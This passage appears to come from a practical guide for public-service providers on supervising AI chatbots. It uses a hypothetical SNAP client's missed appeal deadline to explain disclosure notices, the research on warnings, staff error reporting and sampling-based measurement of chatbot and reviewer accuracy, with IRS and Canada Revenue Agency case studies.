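Providers may read very few conversations. The Home Office uses an AI tool to summarise asylum interviews for its own staff. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. Those checks found a higher error rate than the pilot had, which suggests that pilot results may not hold in daily use. If the county checked a random 0.3% of conversations and 20 clients a month received Denise's answer, it would have about a 6% chance of seeing even one of those 20 conversations in a given month.

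The county can do much better by choosing which conversations to read. About 24 clients a month ask about an appeal just before their benefits stop. A caseworker who spends three minutes on each conversation could read them all in a little over an hour. If she reads each one the next working day and the chatbot has asked for a phone number, she can also call and help any client who received a wrong answer. Denise would have received a call on 21 March, with ten days left to request her hearing.

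## Telling clients and staff what a tool gets wrong

A call the next working day reaches only the clients who left a number and whose conversations staff chose to read. Everyone else depends on what the chatbot's own page says about it. A provider can use that page to tell clients four different things:

| What the client learns | Example from Denise's county | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
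| She is dealing with AI | "This is an AI chatbot, not a caseworker." | Decide whether to use it |
| What it covers | "It explains general SNAP rules. It can't see your case." | Take questions about her own case to staff |
| Where it is known to err | "Its answers about appeals sometimes leave out an earlier deadline." | Look for the missing date |
| How to reach a person or challenge an answer | "Call us from 8 a.m., or report an answer that looks wrong." | Get help or a correction |

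Chatbot laws mostly require only a notice that the user is talking to AI. Denise already knew that when she opened the chatbot, and knowing it gave her no reason to doubt one sentence more than another. Somebody has to test a chatbot to learn where it makes mistakes, and the county has test results that Denise doesn't have.

A button for reporting wrong answers wouldn't have helped her either, since she didn't suspect the answer was wrong. The button also needs careful wording, because a client could easily think that disputing the chatbot's answer starts an appeal against the county's decision.

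### What disclosure does to trust

Some providers may hesitate to mention AI at all. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in every one, people who disclosed that they had used AI lost trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that trust fell by 16% among students whose professor used AI for grading and by 20% among clients of graphic designers. Softer wording, such as a note that a person had reviewed the AI's output, did not prevent the drop.

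Keeping quiet about the use of AI is riskier than disclosing it, because trust fell further when somebody else exposed it. Neville describes the public outcry after Koko, a peer-support platform, used GPT-3 to rewrite messages to people who were seeking help and had not given informed consent.

The experiments apply more to staff-assist tools than to chatbots. Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, studied trust in the person who uses AI, not in the AI itself. Participants saw that person's work as less typical, less committed and less authentic. A client might react that way to a caseworker who mentions that AI drafted her letter, but a chatbot user has no caseworker whose effort she could doubt. In their account for the University of Arizona, the researchers say the loss of trust may also fade as AI becomes more common. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*,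 a 2026 study of news readers, found that some disclosures do not reduce trust even now.

Lower trust is sometimes appropriate. If a chatbot's answers about appeals are usually incomplete, clients should trust them less. Lower trust does harm when it leads someone to give up on a service that would have helped, which is a particular danger for crisis lines. Those services can publish their AI policy so people know it before making contact. Trans Lifeline, for example, states that its support is always human-led and that machine learning does not shape it.

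### Names, personalities and logos

A chatbot with a first name and a chatty manner may make it less clear to people that they are talking to AI, and some evidence suggests it also puts them off. Researchers at George Mason University built two versions of a chatbot for a Minneapolis nonprofit, one with a name and a conversational style and the other more direct. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that people were less likely to stay and engage with the more human-like version, but it does not give the size of the effect. The chatbot was meant to recruit donors and volunteers, though, and a tenant facing eviction may react differently.

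Other nonprofits have had similar experiences. UPchieve, which offers free tutoring, let students choose between a human tutor and an AI one. Only 20% chose the AI, and they rarely came back to it. Students disliked that the AI was "overwhelmingly positive". SameSame Collective gives mental health advice to queer young people over WhatsApp, using automated agents that predate ChatGPT. In its workshops, users enjoyed ChatGPT and Meta's AI more but rated SameSame's simpler service as more trustworthy and more locally relevant.

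None of this shows whether a human-like chatbot makes clients believe more wrong answers. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people agreed with a wrong chatbot more often when it was warm and friendly. But the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists an experiment in which politeness made people less susceptible to invented answers. A sensible compromise is a polite chatbot with a descriptive name, such as "SNAP rules chatbot", and no invented personality.

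The provider's logo may matter more than the chatbot's name. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) argues that a university's logo leads users to think the university has approved a chatbot, and a county seal could easily have the same effect. Blanchard and colleagues add that an organisation often promotes the same tool it warns about. For example, a page that advertises "trusted answers, day and night" weakens the disclaimer below it.

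### Whether warnings change what people do

Blanchard and colleagues separate three things a warning might change: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it and whether they rely on it. A client can doubt an answer and still act on it because she has no other information.

The standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no detectable effect on reliance in a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. They gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, then showed them advice attributed to ChatGPT that contradicted their diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). The interval is wide, so the trial may have missed a real effect. Students also rarely followed the advice even without the warning, which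 left little reliance for it to reduce.

A fixed disclaimer did better on one of two tasks in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered a question, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. For some, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On logic questions from a law school entrance test, participants rejected wrong advice 56% of the time with the reminder and 44% without it, and they followed right advice at least as often. When the task was to estimate the number of objects in a picture, the reminder did not clearly help them tell good advice from bad. Unlike Denise, participants also had their own answers to fall back on.

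A longer warning can make people warier of AI without helping them decide when to use it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 US adults either that short disclaimer or a set of cards about the risks of AI, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (*d* = −0.45), and cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. But the cards did not make people more confident about when to use AI. Participants who knew little about AI lost the most trust and gained no confidence, and many social-service clients probably know little about AI too.

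Telling people how sure the AI is does not solve the problem either. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a single chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Labelling the answer "high confidence" instead of "low confidence" raised its perceived accuracy only from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5. Participants rated wrong answers almost as highly as right ones (3.63 against 3.78), even though the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high.

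Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users about what "confidence" meant. Some took it to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that came from its source. One thought a confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

More detailed signals of uncertainty can lead people to agree with an AI more often or check its sources less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 192 graduates answered eight hard medical questions with an AI that was wrong on four. Shading the words the AI was least sure of raised agreement with it from 67% to 73%. A diagram showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step cut the share of questions on which people opened a source link from 56% to 32%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

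Warnings about specific weaknesses look more promising. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people when they would use an AI for a set of questions, taught them where it tended to fail, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting its failures, a large effect (*d* = 0.88). But on questions about moral scenarios, the share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied a description that didn't fit. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, so clients might find such descriptions harder to apply.

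Blanchard and colleagues reach a similar view of the wider literature. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, and descriptions of where a system fails worked better in the few studies that tested them. None of these experiments involved people seeking benefits or asylum advice.

### Who has to do the checking

The strongest objection to warnings is that they leave the checking to people who came because they couldn't check for themselves. Denise asked the chatbot about her letter because she didn't understand it, so a warning to "check important information" just sends her back to the same letter.

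People often accept wrong answers even when they are well equipped to check them. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, the graduates had links and a search tool beside each answer, but those who saw no uncertainty signals still accepted about half of the wrong answers. Checking does help people who can do it. In a small study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants checked sources on 30 occasions and ended up with the AI's wrong answer on only four. But this doesn't help a client who can't read the source, and Stringham and colleagues leave open how to guide people who realise they shouldn't use an AI but can't do the task themselves.

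The objection is decisive against any notice that asks clients to verify a rule. It has much less force against a notice that asks for something the client can do at once with what she has in front of her, such as reading a date on a letter or confirming her own wages. That gives a provider a way to choose between a warning and something stronger:

| Response | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
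| Warning | The error is occasional, staff can't tell in advance which answers contain it, and the client can check | "You told us you are self-employed. Is that right?" |
| Correction | The provider knows the right answer | Remove last year's work rules from the library |
| Restriction | A mistake could do serious harm, and the client can't check | Don't let the tool tell a trafficking survivor that a contract is safe |

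Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding which errors to teach people about. Coverage is the share of the tool's errors that fit a pattern, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers in that pattern divided by the number of right ones. They used a threshold ratio of 0.5, or at least one wrong answer in three, and suggest a lower threshold where the stakes are high.

In the county's first test, the appeals error appeared in 51 of 60 answers, an error ratio of 51 to 9, or about 5.7. It accounted for 51 of the 144 failures, a coverage of 35%. Invented food pantries accounted for 9 failures, a coverage of 6%, and had an error ratio of 9 to 66, or 0.14.

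By these measures, the appeals error most deserves a warning. But the measures suit people who can't change the tool, and the county can. A chatbot that answers a question incompletely 85% of the time should stop answering it in its own words, and a warning can supplement that change but not replace it. The county should also show only pantries from its directory, however low the ratio, because clients can't check whether a pantry exists without risking a wasted trip.

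### From a disclaimer to a useful notice

The county's approved text on appeals goes to clients who say their benefits are about to stop. Denise asked only how long she had to appeal, so the chatbot might still have given her the general answer. A notice on every answer about appeals would reach clients like her.

The county's page currently says, "This chatbot may produce inaccurate answers." The warning doesn't distinguish between answers about office hours and answers about appeals. A first improvement might be, "Answers about appeals may be incomplete." Denise would then know which answer to doubt, but not what was missing or where to find it.

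The register entry supplies the trigger, the missing deadline and the likely harm. From these, staff can write:

> If you get a letter saying your SNAP will stop or go down, you can ask for a hearing. If you ask before the date in the letter, you can usually keep your SNAP while you wait. If you lose, you may have to pay some of it back. Our chatbot sometimes leaves this out.

Two buttons follow, one to open the hearing request form and one to request a call. Denise could have sent the form at nine that evening without looking up any rule.

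A benefits expert has to check the notice as carefully as any other answer. If the notice left out the sentence about repayment, the county would be making a new omission while correcting an earlier one.

The notice should probably go above the answer, because a client who has just read "90 days" may stop there. It should appear in response to what the client asks, including questions that don't use the word "appeal", such as "They cut off my stamps, what now". Some clients will spend a few seconds reading it unnecessarily, but showing it on every page would be worse, because people may stop noticing a warning they see all the time, or even take it as a sign that the system is trustworthy, as *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests.

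The notice uses plain language, such as "the date in the letter" instead of "the notice period", because the client can find that date. It keeps the official word "hearing" because she will see it on the form. Staff can test the wording by showing it to a few clients and asking what they would do next, and by when. If anyone answers "wait for my payslips", the notice needs rewriting.

A qualified translator should translate each notice in advance so that the chatbot doesn't produce a new translation every time. If the client's letter is in English, the form's English title should appear beside the translated one. Some errors occur in only one language, so each translated notice should also cover the errors specific to its language. Until the county corrects the filter that blocks some questions in Spanish, its Spanish page needs a visible link to a Spanish-speaking adviser.

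A phone caller can't look back at a notice, so the system should ask the question about the letter before it gives the general deadline, wait for a reply, and then offer one step at a time, such as "Say 'hearing' to ask for one now." It can also offer to repeat the deadline or send it by text message. On the website, the notice has to be real text near the answer, because a screen reader may skip words inside an image.

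**Clients in distress** need a much shorter disclosure. Neville points out that people in crisis may be unable to read or fully take in a service's terms. A helpline can say in two short sentences that this is AI and how to reach a person, then repeat how to reach a person whenever the conversation turns to danger. It shouldn't list the tool's weaknesses and expect someone in crisis to watch for them. Warnings may not change these clients' choices much. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, emotional companionship was the only one of five uses for which every group preferred AI to a web search, whatever its members had read about the risks.

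Clients also need a way to decline the use of AI. The toolkit that Sleep and colleagues developed for social services includes the question of whether people can opt out of AI altogether. A link labelled "Talk to a person instead" gives clients little choice if they must then wait on hold for an hour.

### What staff need to know

Staff need more detail than clients because they see many answers, can look up the rules and can act on a pattern. Helpline staff need it too, even if they never use the tool. Suppose Denise had phoned on 21 March to ask where to send her payslips. An adviser who knew about the appeals error would have asked whether she had a letter with a date in it, instead of just giving her the address.

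A one-page sheet for staff can cover four things:

- Current errors, each with a real example. "Misses exceptions" is too vague to use. It is better to print the chatbot's sentence about 90 days beside the corrected version, with the missing deadline marked.
- Accuracy by type of question. A caseworker who knew only the chatbot's overall score, 92%, would trust it on appeals, where it does worst.
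- Recent changes to the model, the documents or the benefit rules, with dates. A caseworker may otherwise keep correcting an error that has gone, or miss a new one.
- How to report an error, and who will reply.

The accuracy figures belong on the staff sheet, not on the client's screen. A caseworker can use "70% right on self-employment" to decide which drafts to check first. A client with a single question needs to know what to do about it, and the interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest that she may misread the percentage.

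Staff reports matter because clients rarely complain. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations with AI and found that in 79% of failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. When they substituted replies from newer models, failures became much rarer, but most were still invisible. If the same share held for the 20 clients a month who get Denise's answer, only about four would show any sign of trouble. The real number is probably lower, since the answer looks complete.

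Staff often see the effects of a chatbot's error weeks later, when a client arrives with a late appeal or the wrong form. Asking where the client got the information can trace the error to the chatbot. Reporting it should take less than a minute, with one button that attaches any available conversation and a box for describing what was wrong. Whoever keeps the error register should then tell the staff member what came of the report, because staff who never hear back are likely to stop reporting.

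### Keeping notices up to date

A notice can go out of date when the tool or the rule changes. Each notice therefore needs a link to its row in the register, an official source for any rule it states, the date of the last test and a named person responsible for it. That person reviews it at fixed intervals and after every change to the model, the documents or the rules.

Suppose the county repairs the search, and all 60 answers in the retest include both deadlines. Sixty answers are too few to rule out the error, so the county keeps the notice. After 300 independent tests without a mistake, the county can delete "Our chatbot sometimes leaves this out", because clients would think the chatbot still had the fault. It should keep the other sentences and both buttons, since they help clients whether or not the chatbot makes mistakes.

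Three months later the supplier updates the model, and 12 of 60 answers omit the earlier deadline. The county switches all answers about appeals to approved text the same day, restores the deleted sentence in every language and sends staff a new example. If the new Spanish notice isn't ready, the old one can stay up as long as its deadline and buttons are still correct. If the state had changed the deadline, the county would have to take the old Spanish notice down at once and replace it with an adviser's number.

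## Measuring whether supervision works in a live service

The figures in the county's error register came from questions that staff wrote. Once a tool is live, clients ask things nobody thought to test, reviewers get tired and suppliers update their models. A provider therefore also has to measure the answers that clients receive.

### What to measure

Suppose Denise's county also uses its tool to draft replies to clients' emails, and staff approve each reply before it goes out. In one month the tool writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch 60 of these and approve the other 40. The handover figures in the table come from the earlier example of a chatbot that watches for signs of danger.

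| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Draft error rate | Wrong drafts ÷ all drafts | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Catch rate | Wrong drafts that reviewers stop or correct ÷ all wrong drafts | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Client error rate | Wrong answers that clients receive ÷ all answers that clients receive | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Wrongful rejection rate | Right drafts that reviewers reject ÷ all right drafts | 45 of 900 (5%) |
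| Missed handovers | Conversations that needed a person but did not get one ÷ all that needed one | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Needless handovers | Handovers that did not need a person ÷ all handovers | 300 of 345 (87%) |
| Waiting time | The median wait, and the wait that one client in 20 exceeds | 4 hours; 2 working days |

If *e* is the draft error rate and *c* is the catch rate, the share of answers that are still wrong when clients receive them is

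*e*(1 − *c*) = 0.10 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.04, or 4%

The county could halve the client error rate either by halving the tool's errors or by raising the catch rate to 80%. The formula assumes that reviewers' replacement answers are always right. In this example, reviewers replace 105 drafts, of which 60 were wrong and 45 were right. If a tenth of the replacements are wrong, about ten more clients are misinformed and the client error rate rises to 5%. The county should therefore check the final answers as well as the drafts.

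The same result can look good or bad depending on the denominator. The 300 needless handovers are 87% of all handovers, but only 3% of the conversations that did not need one. A supplier may quote the 3%, but the 87% better describes the work of the staff who take the calls.

An average can also hide a group of clients whom the tool serves badly. If 27 of 900 English replies and 13 of 100 Spanish replies are wrong, the overall error rate is still 4%, but the Spanish rate is 13%. The county should break down every measure by language, and by other client groups where it already has the information.

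Waiting times and success rates should include clients who gave up. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) left them out when it assessed its live chat, which taxpayers reach through a scripted chatbot. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the agency, added them back for 2023 and 2024 in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). This raised the share of chats that ended without a resolution from about 42% to 54%. In some of the chats counted as resolved, staff had only referred the taxpayer to another part of the IRS.

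Those percentages are approximate because the IRS's records were poor. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, in a system that allowed three. The IRS had set no performance measures for the service, yet made it permanent in June 2025. It has since agreed to set some.

### Measuring the catch rate

The county can't calculate its catch rate from its own records, because they include the 60 errors reviewers caught but not the 40 they missed. To estimate the rate, it can plant errors for reviewers to find, have a second person review the same drafts, or compare the drafts with answers written by experts.

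Staff plant errors by taking drafts from closed cases, putting a known mistake in each and mixing them into the review queue. Airports test screeners in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. At 20 planted drafts a month, the county would need five months to reach 100. It should also plant some drafts that experts have confirmed are right, to see how often reviewers reject those.

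The planted errors have to resemble the real ones in type and proportion. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong phone numbers and 30% of missing deadlines. If the county plants equal numbers of each, it will measure a 60% catch rate. But if four-fifths of the tool's real errors are missing deadlines, reviewers catch only 42% of the real errors. The county can use the error register to estimate roughly how common each type is, but it can't plant types of error that no one has noticed yet.

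The county should tell reviewers that it plants errors, since a secret test could feel like a trap, but not which drafts contain them. Knowing about the test may make reviewers read more carefully, so the measured catch rate is probably a little too high. The county also shouldn't rank individual reviewers on a few drafts, because someone who catches six out of ten errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

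A planted error that reached a client would do the same harm as a real one. The county can prevent this with several precautions:

- Attach each planted draft to an invented client record with no working phone number, email or postal address.
- Set the software to hold every planted draft after the reviewer decides, even if she approves it. Test this before planting anything.
- Tell the reviewer straight away that the draft was planted and show her the mistake, so that she doesn't repeat it to a real client.
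- Compare the list of planted drafts with the list of sent messages every day, and stop planting if one is unaccounted for.
- Never plant an error while a client is on the line. A Citizens Advice adviser using Caddy, for example, could read it aloud before anyone stopped her. Use practice cases for that kind of service.

A blind second review, like the expert check suggested earlier for Caddy's drafts, uses the tool's real errors and puts no client at risk. But both reviewers may miss the same errors. Suppose the second reviewer finds 75 of the county's 100 wrong drafts, including 50 of the 60 that the first reviewer caught. The county would conclude that the first reviewer catches 50 out of 75, or 67%, when the true figure is 60%. It would never learn about the 15 errors that both reviewers missed.

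Canada's tax agency shows what a second look can find. The Canada Revenue Agency has trained evaluators listen to recordings of its call-centre staff and score them against a standard checklist. Several evaluators assess each employee, and team leaders do not assess their own teams, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026). In the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors rechecked 51 of these evaluations:

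| Subject of call | Agency's evaluators: accurate and complete | Auditors: accurate | Auditors: complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 87% | 84% | 74% |
| Benefits | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Business taxes | 100% | 90% | 50% |

The auditors mostly agreed with the evaluators about what staff had said, but found many more omissions. One evaluator had assessed a single answer and marked the whole call accurate, although the other answers were wrong. Fifty-one evaluations are too few to give reliable figures for each subject, and the auditors probably knew the evaluators' verdicts. Still, a second reviewer who checks only whether each statement is true would pass the reply that misled Denise, so the county should ask its second reviewers to list what is missing.

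Comparing drafts with expert answers is the most reliable method and the slowest. An expert writes the answer from the official rules before seeing the draft, then compares the two. To estimate a catch rate of 60% to within ten points, the county needs about 92 wrong drafts. With a draft error rate of 10%, experts would have to check about 920 drafts to find that many, which would take 230 hours at 15 minutes each. A sensible arrangement is to plant a few errors every month and have experts check a smaller random sample once or twice a year, mainly to see whether the planted errors still resemble the real ones.

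### How many answers to check

Estimating the client error rate takes fewer answers than estimating the catch rate. The number needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the accuracy the provider expects, *d* is the margin of error it will accept, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For an expected accuracy of 90% and a margin of three percentage points, *n* is about 385. Halving the margin to 1.5 points takes four times as many, about 1,540.

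The size of the service makes little difference to the sample needed, unless the service is small. A sample of 385 works as well for a million answers as for 50,000, while a service with only 1,000 answers needs about 280. A computer needs to pick the answers at random from the whole period, including nights, weekends and conversations that clients abandoned, because the formula doesn't apply if a supervisor picks them or takes the first 385 on a Monday.

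A sample of this size gives only rough error rates for small groups. If a tenth of the replies are in Spanish, a random sample of 385 would include about 38 Spanish ones. Five errors among them would suggest a Spanish error rate of 13%, but the true rate could be from about 5% to 28%. The county's staff could instead read all 100 Spanish replies each month. They would then need to weight each language by its share of all replies when calculating the overall error rate, because Spanish replies would be overrepresented.

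Serious errors are rarer and harder to measure. As with the retests described earlier, if a random sample of 300 answers contains none, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, if a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month, 100 clients a month could get a seriously wrong answer. The county is better off looking for such errors by reading every conversation on dangerous topics, as it does for appeals, and using the random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

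### AI Answers, a live service that experts scored

AI Answers is a chatbot for the Canadian government's website that answers questions from federal web pages. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), which built it, tried it with the public three times and had experts score some of the answers:

| Trial | Questions | Accuracy | Positive feedback from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 1,763 | 94% | 88% |
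| October–November 2025 | 2,866 | 95% | 77% |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 3,222 | 96.7% | 65% |

These scores are more useful than pre-launch tests because they come from answers that real people received. The samples were also large. Experts scored 994 answers in the second trial, and a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. However, the office does not explain how staff chose which answers to score, and it gives conflicting figures for how many they scored in the first trial.

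The rise in accuracy may not mean that the tool improved. The gap between the second and third trials is barely larger than chance would produce. The third trial also covered different pages and subjects, and 174 of its 1,155 scores came from an AI system.

The accuracy rate depends heavily on what counts as accurate. In the second trial, 95% of answers contained no error, but only 80.5% were "golden", the office's term for fully correct and useful. Roughly one answer in seven was free of errors but not golden. A provider should decide before scoring whether an omission like the one in Denise's answer counts as an error, since changing the definition afterwards could move the result by more than ten points.

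English and French answers scored almost the same in the office's third trial (96.9% and 96.1%), while answers to follow-up questions contained errors slightly more often. There is little evidence for other languages. Experts scored 94 answers in 22 languages in the second trial, about four per language, so the tool could be failing badly in one of them without anyone knowing. The scoring also led departments to find outdated instructions on their own web pages.

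### Why ratings and complaints mislead

AI Answers scored highest for accuracy in the trial where users liked it least. The office attributes the lower satisfaction to the more complex subjects in that trial, and a client may well dislike a correct answer that tells her she doesn't qualify. Clients can also like a wrong answer. Denise would probably have given hers a thumbs-up at nine that evening, because it was quick, clear and reassuring.

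People who leave a rating or complain also differ from those who don't. The Canada Revenue Agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but the Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that this figure came from surveys covering less than 2% of answered calls. The surveys also left out everyone who never got through. Without data on the rest, satisfaction among all callers could be at almost any level. Complaints about the service rose by 145% over three years, which is a reason to investigate but doesn't measure how often staff were wrong either.

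Collecting more ratings won't remove this bias, because they would come from the same kinds of clients. A provider can instead pick clients at random and phone them a week later to ask what they did next. Ratings and complaints are still worth reading for examples of errors to add to the register.

Someone has to read the feedback that users give. At the end of a chatbot session, the IRS asked taxpayers whether the information had been helpful and told them it was collecting their feedback to improve the service. When the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) asked for the results, officials said that they neither collected nor reviewed them. TIGTA's own test found problems that this feedback might have revealed. The chatbot failed to recognise or properly answer 44 of the 53 terms the inspectors typed, including "Debit Card", and its Spanish version had no search box.

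### Charlie and the call centre

Canada's auditors compared a live chatbot with the staff it was meant to relieve. The chatbot, Charlie, has answered general questions about taxes and benefits for the Canada Revenue Agency since 2020. In 2025 the auditors asked it six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two correctly, while publicly available AI tools answered five correctly.

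Six questions are far too few to measure accuracy. Even if they were a random sample of what people ask, two right answers out of six would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 4% to 78%, and five out of six with 36% to almost 100%. These ranges overlap so much that the test can't show whether Charlie was worse than the public tools, though it was a good reason to run a larger one.

The auditors tested staff more thoroughly. They phoned the agency's contact centres 167 times between February and May 2025 with general questions, and also reviewed 153 recordings of real calls:

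| Share of staff answers that were accurate | Individual taxes | Benefits | Business taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' test calls, general questions | 17% | 56% | 54% |
| Recorded calls, general questions | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Recorded calls, questions about the caller's own account | 93% | 98% | 71% |

The Auditor General, Karen Hogan, told MPs that Charlie's 33% was better than callers could expect when phoning with general questions, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*. That is true only of individual taxes, where staff scored 17%. Charlie's six questions were split equally among all three subjects, and staff would have averaged about 42% on the same mix. Neither comparison is reliable because Charlie gave only six answers.

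The Canada Revenue Agency also objected to the 17% figure. In *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025), it pointed out that the figure was based on 50 calls, that about 80% of callers ask about their own accounts, and that its own reviews of more than 100,000 calls a year put staff accuracy at 92%. Fifty calls are enough to show a serious problem, because the true accuracy on questions like the auditors' is probably no higher than about 30%. But the agency is right that the mix of questions matters. If 80% of questions about individual taxes concern the caller's account and staff answer 93% of those correctly, 17% accuracy on the rest still gives 78% overall.

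Charlie can't see anyone's account, so the right baseline is how well staff answer general questions, not the agency's 92%. That baseline is unclear because the test calls and the recordings give very different results. One likely reason is that general questions in real calls include easy ones, such as requests for another office's contact details. Another is the small sample, since only about a fifth of calls are general, which would leave about ten in each group of 51 recordings. A provider can avoid both problems by drawing a few hundred real questions at random and putting them to both the tool and staff who don't know it is a test.

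Staff can be tested in person as well as by phone. US inspectors made 91 surprise visits to IRS offices and asked employees prepared tax questions. On 20 of the visits, employees gave a wrong answer to a question about a spouse's share of a tax refund, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*.

In November 2025 the Canada Revenue Agency replaced its scripted chatbot, Charlie, with a version that uses generative AI. Nardi (2025), in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, reports that the new version was about 90% accurate in pre-release tests. The agency had at one point measured the old version's accuracy against a 70% threshold. That autumn, the agency was expanding the chatbot's sources from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000, according to its *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025).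 If the tests used the smaller set, the 90% figure may not hold for the larger one.

The Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports that the agency's new chatbot answered more than 657,000 questions from 23 February to 30 April 2026. The announcement gives no accuracy figure. If 90% of the answers were correct, about 66,000 were wrong.

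The agency told Parliament that it could not determine precisely how many answers were right without reviewing every transcript. An exact count would require that, but an estimate would be enough. Experts could check 385 random transcripts in about 100 hours and measure the accuracy to within roughly three percentage points. The agency already reviews 100,000 calls a year, so this would add little to its work.

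A later, much smaller check covered nine conversations with the chatbot. According to a summary of the news article *Can you trust the CRA's AI-powered chatbot?*, the tax expert Joseph Devaney found one plainly wrong response, and the chatbot also handled vague questions poorly. One error in nine is consistent with the agency's 90% accuracy figure, but also with an accuracy of little more than 50%.

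### What a trial adds

Checking a sample of answers shows how many are wrong, but not whether clients are better off with the tool or whether a particular safeguard is the reason. To find that out, the provider needs to compare similar clients who did and didn't get the tool or the safeguard.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) recommends considering a randomised trial first, because an organisation can usually control who gets a digital tool and when. It describes three designs, which Denise's county could use like this:

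| What the county randomises | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Half the clients who ask about appeals get a staff call as well as the approved text | Some clients go without something that may help |
| Timing | Six offices start the calls in January and six in April | Few offices, which may differ from one another |
| Encouragement | Everyone can use the chatbot, but half get a message recommending it | Many people ignore the message |

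A phased start suits a service that can't train all its staff at once. Suppose the share of clients who ask for a hearing in time rises from 40% to 52% in the six offices that begin in January, and from 42% to 47% in the six that are still waiting. The calls then appear to have added seven points, which is the 12-point rise minus the five-point rise in the waiting offices. Looking only at the early offices would have attributed all 12 points to the calls. This assumes both groups would have changed by the same amount without the calls, which is more plausible if the county chooses the early offices at random.

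Encouraging some clients to use a tool is a useful way to test it when withholding it from others would be unfair or impractical. Suppose 60% of clients who get a message encouraging them to use a chatbot do so, compared with 20% of the others, and 52% ask for a hearing in time, compared with 50%. For every 100 clients who got it, the message produced 40 extra users and two extra timely requests. The chatbot therefore helped about one in 20 of the extra users (2 ÷ 40) ask in time, if the message affected requests only by getting clients to use the chatbot.

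No trial should withhold information the county already knows clients need. Everyone in these examples would see the approved text with both deadlines, and the trial would test only additions to it. The guidance advises evaluators to consult an ethics committee while designing the study.

AI tools often change during a trial. If the supplier updates the model halfway through, a simple comparison of accuracy before and after the staff calls began can't separate the effect of the calls from the effect of the update. A randomised trial handles this better because both groups get the update at the same time, though the result describes a mixture of two versions. The county should record which model it used on each date and repeat short evaluations after large changes. It also needs to collect baseline figures before launch, because it can't collect them afterwards, and to recruit enough people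 in each language to compare results between languages.

### Why client outcomes are harder to measure

An accurate answer is only one step towards getting the benefits a client needs. A client may be told the right deadline and still miss it because she is ill, or be told the wrong one and have a neighbour correct it. The outcome may also come months later and be held in another agency's records. Clients often use the chatbot without identifying themselves, so nobody can match their conversations to their cases.

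Small effects also take many clients to detect. Suppose 80% of clients who ask about appeals keep their benefits, and the county wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85%. It would need about 900 clients in each group. If 24 clients joined the trial each month, it would last more than six years, and the county would be using a different tool by then.

The county can instead measure an outcome closer to the answer, such as whether the client asks for a hearing before her benefits stop. If a staff call raises the share of clients who do so from 50% to 75%, the trial needs about 55 clients in each group and takes about five months. The link between a timely request and continued benefits is well established in the SNAP rules, so this measure is a reasonable substitute, unlike a thumbs-up or a shorter call.

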